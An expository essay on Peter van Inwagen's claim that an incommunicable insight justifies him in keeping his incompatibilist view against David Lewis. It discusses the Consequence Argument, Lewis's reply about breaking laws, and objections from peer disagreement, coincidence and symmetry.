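# Incommunicable insight as a reason to keep one's view in a philosophical dispute

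## Van Inwagen and Lewis on free will

To claim incommunicable insight is to claim to see a truth that an equally able opponent does not see and that no available argument will make them see. A much-discussed example in the epistemology of disagreement comes from Peter van Inwagen, who has argued since the 1970s that free will cannot exist in a world where the past and the laws of nature settle everything that happens. David Lewis, one of the most influential philosophers of his time, thought that it can. Each knew the other's arguments well, and neither changed his mind. In *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything on Insufficient Evidence?* (1996), van Inwagen asked how he could be justified in keeping his view, and guessed that he had an insight that Lewis lacked and that he did not know how to convey.

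How plausible that guess is depends partly on what van Inwagen and Lewis were arguing about and on how little either could still have missed.

### Determinism and the positions on free will

Determinism is, roughly, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including human choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) gives the usual precise version, on which a complete description of the world at any one time, together with a complete statement of the laws, entails a complete description of the world at any other time. One statement entails another if the first could not be true while the second was false. Lewis used a somewhat stronger version in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. On his version, any two worlds that have our laws and match exactly at one time match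 exactly at all times. The difference does not affect his dispute with van Inwagen.

Determinism in this sense does not imply that anybody could predict the future, even in principle, and it is not the same as the claim that every event has a cause. It also differs from fatalism. A fatalist reasons that if there is already a truth about what I will do tomorrow, then I must do it. Most philosophers consider this a mistake, because a statement can be true without being necessary or unavoidable, so an incompatibilist needs a better argument.

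Van Inwagen uses "free will" to mean that people are sometimes able to act otherwise than they do. Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist if determinism is true, and incompatibilism is the view that it cannot. Neither position requires an opinion about whether determinism is true, which is an open question in physics. Van Inwagen is a libertarian (the term is unrelated to the political view), meaning an incompatibilist who thinks that we have free will and that determinism is therefore false. An incompatibilist who accepts determinism and concludes that we lack free will is a hard determinist. Some philosophers think that free will is impossible for creatures like us whether or not determinism is true, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts them in a separate category because their reason for denying free will isn't determinism.

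### The Consequence Argument

Van Inwagen thought of his argument in the autumn of 1965, as a first-year graduate student at the University of Rochester. He recounts in *Thinking about Free Will* (2017) that he made a remark that took incompatibilism for granted, and a second-year student named Myles Brand told him that most philosophers believed the opposite, and why. The argument occurred to him on the spot, more or less complete. His paper was repeatedly rejected by referees who thought its conclusion was known to be false, which was a common attitude. Donald Davidson, one of the leading philosophers of the period, wrote in 1973 that he knew of no argument for incompatibilism "that is more than superficially plausible". *Philosophical Studies* published the paper in 1975, and van Inwagen's book *An Essay on Free Will* (1983) gave three formal versions of what he regarded as a single argument.

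Suppose that Alice lives in a deterministic world and is in prison, where she will in fact remain. If she is nevertheless able to escape, then she is able to bring about a future in which she escapes. That future might involve a break, so that the present did not follow from the past. It might follow smoothly from a past that differed from ours all the way back to the Big Bang, or it might have different laws of nature. Van Inwagen thinks it obvious that Alice can't bring about a future of any of these kinds. If he is right, she is not able to escape, and nobody in her world is able to do anything they don't in fact do.

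The best-known formal version, which the website Information Philosopher reproduces in part, turns this into a short derivation. It needs a few symbols. "Np" means that p is true and no one has, or ever had, a choice about whether p. The box, "□p", means that p is necessary in the broadest sense and could not have been false under any circumstances. "p ⊃ q" is "if p then q" in the thinnest sense logicians use, in which it rules out only the case where p is true and q is false. Two rules govern N:

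- **Alpha:** from □p, infer Np.
- **Beta:** from Np and N(p ⊃ q), infer Nq.

Alpha is hard to dispute. Seven is necessarily a prime number, and no one has a choice about that. Beta is the rule that if no one has a choice about p, and no one has a choice about whether q is true if p is, then no one has a choice about q. For example, if no one has a choice about whether the sun will swell up, and no one has a choice about whether the oceans will boil away if it does, then no one has a choice about whether the oceans will boil away. Beta seems right, although van Inwagen later had to repair it.

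Now let P₀ be the complete state of the world at some moment in the distant past, before there were any people. Let L be all the laws of nature joined into one statement, and let P be any truth at all, for instance that Alice stays in prison. Assume determinism. Then:

1. □((P₀ & L) ⊃ P). This is what determinism implies: the past and the laws together entail P.
2. □(P₀ ⊃ (L ⊃ P)). This is line 1 with its parts rearranged by elementary logic.
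3. N(P₀ ⊃ (L ⊃ P)). From line 2, by Alpha.
4. NP₀. A premise: no one has a choice about the distant past.
5. N(L ⊃ P). From lines 3 and 4, by Beta.
6. NL. A premise: no one has a choice about the laws of nature.
7. NP. From lines 5 and 6, by Beta.

P could have been any truth, so if determinism is true, no one has or ever had a choice about anything.

A compatibilist who accepts Alpha can reject the premise about the past, the premise about the laws, or Beta. Much of the later literature focused on Beta. In *Incompatibilism proved* (2020), Alexander Pruss contends that this was a distraction. He defines having no choice so that a version of Beta can be proved, given one plausible axiom about what would have happened if things had gone differently. On his account, the remaining question is whether the distant past and the laws are up to us. Lewis had challenged the premise about the laws from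 the start of the debate.

### Lewis's reply

Lewis published "Are We Free to Break the Laws?" in 1981. He was answering the version of 1975, which, as Danilo Šuster notes in *Arguing about Free Will*, does not use Beta. It concerns a single person, J, who at a certain time T did not raise his hand. John Martin Fischer (1986), in *Van Inwagen on Free Will*, sets out the closely similar version from van Inwagen's book. Here P₀ is the state of the world at some moment before J was born, L is the laws again, and P is the state of the world at T, which includes J's hand being down. If J could have raised his hand, then he could have rendered P false. Under determinism P₀ and L together entail P, so he could have rendered the combination of P₀ and L false. Then come the two premises that Lewis attacked:

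- **Premise 5:** if J could have rendered the combination of P₀ and L false, then he could have rendered L false.
- **Premise 6:** J could not have rendered L false.

It follows that J could not have raised his hand.

Lewis puts himself in J's place. His hand is resting on his desk, and he says that he could have raised it even supposing that the world is deterministic. If he had, he thinks, some law of nature would have been broken. He rejects the alternatives, which are that there would have been a contradiction or that the whole of history would have been different back to the beginning of time. By "broken" he means that some statement which is in fact a law would have been false, and so would not have been a law. He does not mean that something would have been a law and also had an exception, which he regards as a contradiction in terms.

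Lewis then has an imaginary opponent jeer at him for claiming the power to break the laws of nature. Can he also bend spoons? Lecture notes on the paper, which share its title, *Are We Free to Break the Laws?*, quote the exchange and set out the distinction with which Lewis meets it:

- **The weak thesis:** there is something I am able to do, and had I done it, a law would have been broken.
- **The strong thesis:** I am able to break a law.

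Lewis accepts the weak thesis and rejects the strong one because of the order of events. If he had raised his hand at noon, a small event that violated the actual laws would have had to occur just before noon, perhaps the firing of a few neurons in his brain that did not in fact fire. Lewis calls such an event a miracle. The miracle would have helped to cause the raising of his hand, but the raising of his hand would neither have been the miracle nor have caused it. By contrast, if a man threw a stone faster than light, his throw would itself violate a law or cause something that did. Lewis agrees that no one has an ability like that, but denies that he needs one to raise his hand.

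Lewis uses this distinction to locate the argument's error. A person could have rendered a statement false in the strong sense if he was able to do something that would itself have made the statement false or caused an event that did. He could have rendered it false in the weak sense if he was able to do something such that, had he done it, the statement would have been false, whatever made it so. In the weak sense, Premise 6 is false, because L would have been false had J raised his hand. In the strong sense, Premise 6 is true but Premise 5 is false, because raising the hand would by itself have guaranteed that P₀ and L were not both true, but would not have been or caused the event that broke the law. Lewis objects that the argument looks sound only if the reader shifts from one sense to the other.

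The same distinction applies to the derivation with Beta. If "no choice" is read in the weak sense, line 6, the premise about the laws, is false. If it is read in the strong sense, lines 5 and 6 are both true. Line 5 is true because L would have been false had J raised his hand, and "L ⊃ P" is true whenever L is false, so J could not have made it false. But line 7 is false, since raising the hand would itself have made P false. Beta therefore leads from two truths to a falsehood. So Lewis can answer both versions of the argument, though he has to reject a premise on one reading and a rule of inference on the other.

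Fischer adds an objection to van Inwagen's evidence that the laws are out of our hands. In van Inwagen's story, a bureaucrat orders an engineer to build a spaceship that travels faster than light. When the engineer objects that a law of nature forbids it, the bureaucrat agrees but urges him to work hard and be clever. Van Inwagen rightly calls this demand incoherent. But such a ship would break a law by flying faster than light, so the story shows only that no one can do something that would be or cause a violation, which Lewis never disputed. It does not show that no one can do something that a small violation would have had to precede. To support that stronger conclusion, van Inwagen needs either a different kind of example or readers who find the conclusion evident without one.

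### Van Inwagen's answer

Van Inwagen's full answer, "Freedom to Break the Laws", appeared in 2004, three years after Lewis died. He objects that Lewis's account implies that ordinary people are able to perform miracles, which nobody is able to do. A review of *Thinking about Free Will* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews takes Lewis's side. The reviewer argues that performing a miracle, in the ordinary sense, is making one happen, and that Lewis has explained why raising one's hand would not be that. The reviewer expects van Inwagen to fall back on the weaker claim that it is incredible that I am able to do something such that, if I did it, a miracle would have occurred, no matter what caused what. The reviewer replies on Lewis's behalf that we have no firm intuitions about this weaker claim. We find it obvious that we can't *make* the laws or the past different, but talk of what else would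 have been so is a philosopher's construction that common sense doesn't address.

The reviewer supports this with an example. A woman has a button in front of her and no desire at all to press it, so she doesn't. The reviewer says that the woman was of course able to press it, and that if she had, she would have wanted to, since otherwise she would have had no reason to do it. So the woman was able to do something such that, had she done it, the recent past would have been slightly different, and nobody finds this alarming. The example is neat, but it does not persuade van Inwagen, who had argued years before that a person who sees no reason whatever to do a thing is not able to do it. He therefore denies that the woman could have pressed the button. Most people will find that hard to accept, but he accepts it openly, and his position is consistent.

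The reviewer's verdict that Lewis's reply is decisive is too strong. It depends on a claim about which intuitions people have, and van Inwagen reports having the one the reviewer says is missing. Other sympathetic readers have been more guarded. In *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, Helen Beebee, a philosopher who works on laws and causation, agrees with Lewis that acting freely in a deterministic world does not require an ability to perform miracles. But Lewis took laws to be the best summary of the patterns in what actually happens, rather than something that compels events. Beebee argues that, given this theory, he cannot rule out that we have such an ability anyway, and she counts this against the theory. To repair the reply, she thinks, a compatibilist needs a broadly conditional account of ability, on which being able to do something depends on what one would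 do under certain conditions. Incompatibilists tend to reject such accounts, so the two sides now disagree about the meaning of "able" much as they disagreed about laws.

### How the profession divides

Most philosophers lean toward Lewis's view, compatibilism. In the 2009 PhilPapers Survey, an online poll of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 59.1 percent of respondents accepted compatibilism (34.8 percent) or leaned toward it (24.3 percent). Another 13.7 percent favored libertarianism, and about 12 percent favored the view that there is no free will. A further 4.1 percent were undecided, and 2.8 percent found the question too unclear to answer. When Bourget and Chalmers repeated the survey in 2020, about 59 percent favored compatibilism, about 19 percent libertarianism, and about 11 percent no free will.

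Van Inwagen does not find the 2009 survey figures troubling, and his reasons deserve some weight. Many philosophers now use "compatibilism" for the thesis that moral responsibility is compatible with determinism. Some of them would grant that the ability to do otherwise is not, because they think responsibility doesn't require that ability. As van Inwagen uses the terms, these people are not his opponents, but the survey counts them with Lewis. He also doubts that the survey shows much about specialists. Some years earlier he had put the question to Ted Warfield, who knew the opinions of an unusually wide range of philosophers. Warfield's impression was that most analytic philosophers were compatibilists, but that most of those who had worked on free will were incompatibilists. This is only one man's estimate and should not be given much weight. Still, because the word is ambiguous and the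 views of specialists are uncertain, the survey does not establish that either van Inwagen or Lewis is in the minority.

### Two peers after full disclosure

By the end of the 1980s the main arguments had been in print for years. Van Inwagen's argument dated from 1975, Lewis's reply from 1981 and van Inwagen's book from 1983, and critics such as Fischer had examined the premises of van Inwagen's argument one by one. In 1996 van Inwagen wrote that he had done all he could to get his point across to Lewis, and that Lewis "understands perfectly every argument that I could produce". Neither man changed sides afterwards. An outline found among Lewis's papers after his death sketches a new compatibilist account of ability, on which a person is able to do something if and only if there is no obstacle to doing it. In their commentary on the outline, Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle explain that an obstacle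 is something that would robustly prevent the act. Van Inwagen was still working on the subject in 2025, when, according to Andrew M. Bailey's bibliography *Papers by Peter van Inwagen*, he published "Ginet's principle: Our freedom is the freedom to add to the given past".

Van Inwagen did not blame the deadlock on a lack of ability, care or honesty in Lewis, though any of these would have been an easy explanation. He called Lewis "a philosopher of truly formidable intelligence and insight and ability", held that he had understood everything, and later described the 1981 paper as "the finest essay that has ever been written in defense of compatibilism". His remarks about politics in the 1996 essay show that he also rejected explanations that appeal to dishonesty. On many contested political questions, he says, both sides include learned people who keep to the highest intellectual standards,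 and he finds it ludicrous to treat the opposing view as indefensible in the way that astrology is. Philosophers on the other side had also treated him fairly. Anthony Kenny and Derek Parfit helped to get *An Essay on Free Will* published at Oxford, though neither can have had any sympathy with its conclusions. Van Inwagen says this taught him the hard lesson that a book can be thoroughly wrong-headed and still good.

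Epistemologists call someone a *peer* if that person is about as well informed as oneself, and about as able to judge, on the question at issue. Van Inwagen's standard is that the other person should be at least as well qualified "by all objective and external criteria", and by that standard Lewis was at least his peer on free will. *Full disclosure* is the stage at which both sides know and understand every argument the other can state. Before then, they may disagree only because one of them has not yet heard something, and the remedy is to keep talking. After full disclosure, neither side has anything more to share, or at least nothing it knows how to put into words.

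On a *conciliatory view*, a person who learns that a peer disagrees should move toward the peer's opinion. Suppose that van Inwagen is 90 percent confident of incompatibilism and Lewis is 10 percent confident of it. On the strictest conciliatory views, both should end up near 50 percent. The appeal of this is easy to see in small matters. If two people who are equally good at arithmetic add up the same column of figures and get different totals, it would be odd for either to insist on his own before checking again. A *steadfast view* holds that one may sometimes keep one's opinion despite a peer's disagreement. Someone with a steadfast view can therefore agree about the column of figures and still think that philosophy, or some particular dispute, is different.

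Van Inwagen takes the steadfast side. His main reason in the 1996 essay is that if philosophical disagreement always obliged people to give up their opinions, the result would be what he calls philosophical skepticism, the condition of someone who has listened to many debates and never declared a winner. Philosophers disagree about nearly everything of importance, and he doubts that even 95 percent of a single generation of American analytic philosophers agreed on any significant thesis in 1987. He knew of no philosopher who lived as a skeptic of this kind, and he did not intend to be the first. A conciliationist can answer that an unwelcome conclusion may still be correct, and that philosophers may be more confident than they should be. Van Inwagen does not claim to have shown otherwise. He says that he is confident he is right about free will, that something must justify his belief, and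 that he does not know what that justification is.

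## The claim to an insight that cannot be conveyed

Van Inwagen's best guess about his justification developed from a remark about religion. In *Quam Dilecta* (1994), an essay on how he came to be a Christian after forty years outside the Church, he quotes a passage he had written a little earlier about his reasons for converting. He thought he could probably write those reasons down in a few pages, but he knew that people as intelligent as he was could accept every word and remain agnostics, atheists or Muslims. The pages might leave something out, either because some of his reasons were impossible to communicate or because he lacked the skill to communicate them. He lacks that skill when he believes that a woman called Jane is angry. His reasons have something to do with the corners of her mouth and the pitch of her voice, but he can't put them into words.

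Later in the essay, van Inwagen applies the idea to Lewis. They disagreed about free will and two other theses. Van Inwagen believes that unrealized possibilities are not physical objects, whereas Lewis held that other possible worlds are as real and solid as ours. Van Inwagen also believes that human beings do not extend through time as they extend through space, whereas Lewis thought that a person has earlier and later parts, much as a road has stretches. On all three, van Inwagen supposes that he has some philosophical insight Lewis lacks. He printed nearly the same paragraph in 1996, with a small addition limiting the insight to "these three particular theses", in the essay that *Rethinking Disagreement* (2014) counts as a key founding text of the recent debate. Lewis knew about the suggestion, because van Inwagen thanks him in a closing note for conversations on the topic of the paper.

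Van Inwagen admits that this guess may be wrong. He is much surer that his belief has some justification than that insight provides it.

### Why he thinks the arguments are not enough

Van Inwagen thinks he needs an insight as well as the Consequence Argument because the argument is public. Anyone who has read and understood it has the evidence it provides, and that includes Lewis. Van Inwagen calls this evidence in the courtroom or laboratory sense, and his examples include photographs, sworn statements, meter readings and arguments on a printed page. If such evidence were good enough to establish a philosophical thesis, he thinks, most of the careful and qualified people who had it would accept the thesis, but they don't. So either he is not entitled to his belief, or his evidence includes something that is not public.

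Van Inwagen himself points to a gap in this reasoning. *Quam Dilecta* goes on to present arguments for Christianity that he considers good reasons, though he says they will almost certainly not convince anyone. He writes that "the best argument does not guarantee converts, even among the ideally rational". If that is true of arguments for Christianity, it should also be true of arguments about free will. The Consequence Argument could then be good enough by itself, even though it did not convince Lewis, and van Inwagen would need no further evidence to explain why he is entitled to accept it.

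Van Inwagen would still have to explain why the argument did not persuade Lewis. Perhaps Lewis responded badly to a good argument. Van Inwagen never says this, and it fits poorly with what he says about Lewis's ability and understanding. Or perhaps a fully rational person may either accept or reject the argument. Van Inwagen is drawn to this explanation, but he later found an objection he could not answer. An incommunicable insight is attractive because it would let him avoid both explanations.

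### Politics and religion

Van Inwagen extends the guess to politics. He imagines a country called Ruritania, in which learned and honest people disagree about whether the Syndicalist Party would save the nation or ruin it. The party's supporters think they can answer their opponents' arguments, but they know their opponents would have a respectable reply, and so on without end. Van Inwagen's own political opinions are in much the same position, since some of the people who reject them are as well qualified to discuss politics as Lewis was to discuss philosophy. He is again inclined to say that he must have an insight these people lack.

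Van Inwagen's extension to politics is less natural than he makes it seem. His examples of political claims include that capital punishment does not deter crime and that a country with a weak military makes war more likely. He insists, correctly, that these are matters of empirical fact. But nobody can see that the death penalty fails to deter murder by reflecting on which statements entail which. An incommunicable insight into deterrence would have to be something like an experienced official's sense of how people behave, which data could show to be wrong. So even if van Inwagen is right that he has an insight in both philosophy and politics, it can hardly be the same kind of insight.

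His use of the guess in religion is more careful. The title of the 1996 essay comes from W. K. Clifford, a Victorian mathematician and philosopher, who held that it is wrong always, everywhere and for anyone to believe anything on insufficient evidence. Van Inwagen complains that writers who quote Clifford apply his rule to religious belief and to almost nothing else. He asks them what they mean by evidence. If they mean public evidence, most philosophical and political beliefs break the rule along with religious ones. If they also count incommunicable insight as evidence, some philosophical beliefs may satisfy the rule, but these writers can no longer be confident that every religious believer breaks it, because they have no particular reason to think that all believers lack such insight.

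This is an argument against a double standard, and van Inwagen says that it does not show that any religious belief is justified. He also does not think that allowing insight as evidence would make everyone's beliefs justified. He asks whether anyone believes that the philosophical beliefs of Rudolf Carnap and Martin Heidegger were both justified, or the political beliefs of both Henry Kissinger and Kim Il-Sung. (Carnap, a champion of logic and science, thought that some of Heidegger's best-known sentences were meaningless.) So some people who think they have an insight must have only an *apparent insight*, a state that feels the same whether or not what it presents is true.

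### Two philosophers with the same evidence

Van Inwagen returned to the problem in *Listening to Clifford's Ghost* (2009), where he asks whether anyone ever holds a philosophical belief on sufficient evidence. He sets aside beliefs that nobody disputes, and he distinguishes positive beliefs, which state a philosophical position, from negative ones, which merely reject one. In his example, learning that a spy is not in London tells us very little, because he could still be almost anywhere. Similarly, someone who believes that utilitarianism is false does not yet hold any theory of ethics. A cautious philosopher could hold many negative beliefs without much risk, but that option isn't available for free will. Incompatibilism is a positive belief despite its name, and rejecting it means accepting compatibilism, which is also a position.

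Suppose that two philosophers have the same evidence about a belief of this kind, and that one accepts it while the other accepts its denial. There are three possibilities: neither is rational, exactly one is, or both are. Each is unwelcome when the two philosophers are van Inwagen and Lewis. If neither is rational, van Inwagen should give up incompatibilism and presumably most of his other disputed views. If only one is, he has to call either himself or Lewis irrational, and he is unwilling to do either. If both are, their shared evidence does not favor either side, and it is hard to say what supports van Inwagen's belief.

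He sets out the trouble with the last verdict in "We're Right. They're Wrong", his chapter in Feldman and Warfield's collection *Disagreement* (2010). Evidence, he says, is supposed to direct the formation of beliefs. The argument then runs as follows:

1. It was rational for Lewis to be a compatibilist.
2. So Lewis's evidence did not direct him away from compatibilism, which means that it did not direct him toward incompatibilism.
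3. Van Inwagen's evidence is the same as Lewis's.
4. So van Inwagen's evidence does not direct him toward incompatibilism either.

If the conclusion is true, it is hard to see how van Inwagen could rationally be an incompatibilist. He finds it difficult to reply, which tempts him to deny line 3. Perhaps he has some interior evidence that Lewis did not have.

The denial would solve several problems. In the same chapter van Inwagen describes a case about another woman called Jane. Two people believe, on good evidence, that she is honest. Then one of them happens to find a well-hidden document proving that she has been defrauding her employers. Nobody could blame the other for not knowing about it, and he remains rational in thinking her honest. But the finder has no reason to move toward his opinion, because she knows exactly what evidence he lacks. If van Inwagen's insight were like the document,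 he and Lewis could both be rational, Lewis would have made no mistake in reasoning, and it could still be true that any one body of evidence supports at most one side. Unlike the insight, however, the document can be shown to the other person.

### What the insight could be

Van Inwagen says little about what he might have seen. In the 2010 chapter he suggests, without much conviction, that he may see that one statement in the debate entails another, while his opponents do not. He adds that he can't put this into words. Taken literally, that is puzzling, because anyone who can state two claims can also state that the second follows from the first. Van Inwagen had been stating such entailments since 1975, but he could not get Lewis to find them evident. Adding the entailment to the argument as another premise would not have helped, since Lewis would still have had to see that the premise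 was true.

Van Inwagen could also have seen the truth of a premise already in the dispute. This is the most likely reading of his claim, given where the dispute ended up. He finds even Lewis's weak thesis about breaking laws incredible. He can state his view in a sentence, which Lewis understood and rejected. So he can communicate the content of the insight, if it is one, but not whatever makes it evident to him. Philosophers usually call such a state an intuition, and calling it incommunicable adds only that no available argument will produce it in someone who lacks it.

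The examples van Inwagen gives in 2010 are mostly cases of recognition. He sometimes knows that his wife is angry when no one else does, and he can't explain how. He also mentions the chicken sexer, who sorts newly hatched chicks by sex without being able to say what distinguishes them, though he isn't sure that chicken sexers exist. These are good examples of evidence that a person has but can't express, but they are not much like his disagreement with Lewis about free will. A husband has watched his wife's face for years, and he usually finds out afterwards whether he was right. Van Inwagen and Lewis had read the same papers, and it is hard to think of any feature of the problem that only one of them had observed.

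Whichever of these the insight is, it has to be consistent with van Inwagen's statement that Lewis understood every argument perfectly. If perfectly understanding a sound argument includes seeing that it is sound, then Lewis could not have understood the argument perfectly and still lacked the insight. So van Inwagen must mean only that Lewis knew what each sentence meant, how each step was meant to work, and what van Inwagen would say to each objection. His 1981 paper is good evidence that Lewis understood the argument in this sense, since it distinguishes two readings of an expression that van Inwagen had used without distinguishing them.

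This gap between understanding and seeing almost disappears for very simple inferences. Someone who grants that it is raining, and that the streets are wet if it is raining, but doubts that the streets are wet, probably doesn't understand the word "if". But van Inwagen himself had to repair the rule Beta, so a person can understand that rule as well as anyone does and still be wrong about whether it is valid. Lewis could therefore have missed something without misunderstanding anything. But it also means that van Inwagen once thought an invalid version of the rule was valid. His apparent insight on that point was not a real one, since nobody can see the truth of something false.

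### Not yet, or never

"Incommunicable" can mean that a person has not yet found the words for an insight, or that no words could convey it. Van Inwagen does not choose between these. In *Quam Dilecta* he allows that he may lack the skill to communicate his reasons, and in 1996 he says that the insight is incommunicable, or at least that he doesn't know how to communicate it. Most of his examples suggest the first, weaker meaning. A patient observer with a film of Jane's face and a recording of her voice could presumably work out which signs reveal her anger. Mathematicians, as he notes, are often certain of a result before they can prove it, and often find the proof later.

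If van Inwagen's insight is only unstated so far, then he and Lewis never quite reached full disclosure. Neither had yet formulated the argument that would express it, and the sensible course was to keep looking. The origin of the Consequence Argument fits this fairly well, since van Inwagen took incompatibilism for granted before he had an argument for it. He may have been putting into words something he already saw. But a person who is merely attached to an opinion will also produce an argument when challenged, so the story does not show which happened.

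The difficulty for this version is that van Inwagen has restated the argument for decades without finding the missing piece that would make compatibilists see what he sees. The restatements have instead brought out assumptions that the two sides judge differently. He could still hope to find that piece, but the claim that the words will come eventually should lose some credibility as the years pass, especially when the person looking for them is as articulate as van Inwagen.

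If the insight could never be put into words, the passage of time is no objection. But the claim then becomes very hard to assess, because van Inwagen would expect to fail to convey the insight whether he had it or there was nothing to convey. This version also needs an explanation of why an insight into abstract matters should be confined to one person's mind. One has to be present to see the anger on Jane's face, whereas seeing what follows from the laws of nature doesn't depend on where one is.

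### The neural quirk

Van Inwagen does offer an account of this in 2010, though as something he might say and not as something he believes. On this account, a neural accident lets him see an entailment that other philosophers can't. He borrows the phrase "neural quirk" from Richard Rorty, who had used it for another purpose. Van Inwagen insists that the quirk does not make his mind better than other philosophers' minds. Their faculties are as reliable as his but not identical, and on this one question the difference happens to favor him.

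If Superman looks through a wall and sees a bomb, Lois Lane may still be rational in believing that the room behind it is empty, since she can't see through walls. In that respect the case is like the quirk. But Superman can see through any ordinary wall, and Lois Lane is not his peer about what lies behind walls. Van Inwagen is trying to describe someone more like a person who saw through a single wall once by luck.

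This claim is coherent. Suppose van Inwagen and Lewis each get 80 percent of yes-or-no philosophical questions right, and their errors are independent. Then each is right where the other is wrong on 16 percent of the questions (0.8 × 0.2). So it is ordinary for one of two equally good philosophers to see something the other misses, and no quirk is needed to explain it.

By the same arithmetic, the quirk does not explain why van Inwagen should favor his own view over Lewis's on a particular question. The two men disagree on 32 percent of the questions, and each is right in half of those cases. If van Inwagen knows only that Lewis disagrees with him about a question, he should give himself even odds of being right. To justify better odds, he needs some sign that this is one of the disputed questions he happened to get right, and Lewis could claim to have such a sign too.

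### The coincidence objection

Van Inwagen himself objects to the idea, because free will is not a special case for him. He accepts many philosophical theses that many able philosophers deny, so he has to ask whether a quirk has given him the decisive evidence every time. There are two ways this could have happened, and he finds neither easy to believe. If the same quirk is responsible every time, it starts to look less like an accident and more like a superior mind. If the quirk is different each time, a series of helpful accidents has all happened to him.

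The size of the coincidence depends on how many disputes there are and on how likely he is to be right in each. Suppose there are ten independent disputes and he has even odds in each. The probability that he is right in all ten is then one in 2¹⁰, or one in 1,024. Even if he has a 70 percent chance of being right in each, the probability is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8 percent, and he should expect to be wrong in three of them. To have an even chance of being right in all ten, he would need to be right about 93 percent of the time when he disagrees with his peers, and someone with that record would not be their peer.

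A philosopher is more likely to be right in all ten disputes than the figures imply, because real philosophical disputes are not independent. His views on possibility, time and free will are usually connected, and so are his opponents' views. In the extreme case, where his ten views are either all true or all false, a 50% chance of being right about one is a 50% chance of being right about all ten. But the probability that he is wrong about everything rises in the same way. And if a single gift explains why he is right about all of them, he is claiming a superior mind, which he wanted to avoid.

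The figures count much more heavily against a claim to insight in every case than against a single belief. A person who is 70 percent confident of each of ten theses can consistently believe all ten while expecting three to be false. But he must then admit that about three of his apparent insights are not insights, though he can't tell which. So he can say that insight probably explains why he holds any one of his views, but not that it explains why he holds all of them.

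A selection effect might remove the coincidence more neatly. A philosopher might consider two hundred disputed questions over his career, have a lucky insight into ten of them, and suspend judgment about the rest. He would then have an insight behind every disputed view he holds, without having been luckier than his colleagues. But he would also have to be very good at suspending judgment when he has no insight. If van Inwagen is right, Lewis held his view about free will without an insight behind it. A philosopher who reliably avoids a mistake that someone as good as Lewis made is not merely lucky, so this reply also requires him to claim superior ability.

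### Claiming only a few insights

Van Inwagen could instead claim much less. In an addition from 1996, he limits the insight to three theses, which is easier to believe than insight into ten. If he had an even chance of being right about each thesis, he would be right about all three one time in eight, and with a 70 percent chance on each, about 34 percent of the time. Being right about all three could therefore be luck and would need no special explanation.

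He does not keep to the limit, however, since later in the same essay he is inclined to claim an insight in politics as well. A limited claim also seems unlikely to do what he wants. He introduced the insight to explain how he can hold disputed philosophical views at all. If it covers only three of them, his other views need a different justification. If they have one, it might well cover free will too, and the insight would be unnecessary. If they have none, he ought to give them up, which would bring him much closer to the philosophical skepticism he was trying to avoid.

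The limited claim would suit a philosopher who suspended judgment on most disputed questions and claimed to see the answer to only two or three. She would face no serious objection from coincidence, but she would still have to say what distinguishes those questions from the rest. The obvious answer is that the truth about them strikes her with unusual force. How much this supports her view depends on how often things that strike her with that force turn out to be true.

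### Clifford's ghost

By the end of the 2010 chapter, van Inwagen has given up the guess. He still finds it tempting, but he thinks it more plausible that he and Lewis had the same evidence about free will, and that either both were rational or neither was. Feldman and Warfield note that their contributors finished their chapters in 2007 and 2008, so van Inwagen was not reconsidering the 2009 paper in his. He changed his mind sometime between 1996 and 2008.

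Van Inwagen would like to say that both he and Lewis were rational, but he imagines the ghost of Clifford objecting. If the shared evidence did not direct Lewis away from compatibilism, the ghost argues, it does not direct van Inwagen toward incompatibilism, so some inner inclination to believe must be moving him instead. But only attention to evidence tracks the truth, so if his belief comes from anything else, he might as well have chosen it by tossing a coin.

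Van Inwagen says he has no answer to this. He is unwilling to become an agnostic about everything except what people can verify empirically, and he doubts that he or almost anyone else could. He also cannot believe that his opinions are irrational. Philosophers went on discussing the puzzle, for example in "Rational Peer Disagreement upon Sufficient Evidence", a chapter in *Peter van Inwagen* (Jansen and Näger 2018), a volume of papers on his work. His replies to the contributors fill seventy pages of the book, according to *Papers by Peter van Inwagen*.

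The ghost's objection would have had much less force against van Inwagen's 1996 view. If he had an insight, something did direct him toward incompatibilism, and it was connected with the truth, because having an insight means seeing that something is so. He gave up that view because he could not believe that he had been so lucky so often. That is a good reason to doubt that all his disputed views rest on insight, but it does not show that he lacked an insight about free will.

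## The objection that the opponent can say the same

Van Inwagen could escape the objection from coincidence by claiming an insight about free will alone. He would still face a simpler objection, which is that Lewis could have said the same thing. Lewis could have guessed that he saw how free will and determinism fit together, that van Inwagen for all his merits did not see it, and that he knew of no way to show him. As an argument, the objection runs as follows:

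1. After full disclosure, van Inwagen's reason for preferring his own view to Lewis's is that he has an apparent insight into incompatibilism.
2. Lewis has an equally good reason of the same kind for preferring compatibilism.
3. If two peers have equally good reasons of this kind on opposite sides, neither is justified in keeping his view.
4. So van Inwagen's apparent insight does not justify him in keeping his view.

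Line 2 describes *symmetry*, the condition in which neither side has better grounds for thinking itself right. It follows directly from "Lewis can say the same" only if that phrase means that Lewis can make the claim with equal justification, rather than just that he can utter it, or utter it sincerely.

### Uttering the claim, meaning it, and having equal grounds

Lewis could certainly have said the same thing, and so could someone who had never thought about free will. If that were enough to defeat a claim, nobody could justifiably claim to have seen anything. A woman watches a robbery, and the robber's brother says that he was there too and saw something different. She still has her reason to believe what she saw, provided she knows that the brother was abroad.

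The opponent's sincerity does not put the two sides in equally good positions either. In *Belief in the Face of Controversy*, Hilary Kornblith imagines helping a young child who insists that five plus seven is thirteen. The child is sincere and may feel as certain as Kornblith does, but Kornblith has no reason to reconsider because he knows that he is much better at addition. If two people sincerely claim opposite insights, the feeling of insight must be fallible, as van Inwagen accepts, but it can still be good evidence.

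Equal justification threatens van Inwagen's appeal to incommunicable insight. If Lewis had grounds for trusting his apparent insight that were as good as van Inwagen's, Lewis could match any point van Inwagen made in his own favor, unless that point assumed that incompatibilism is true.

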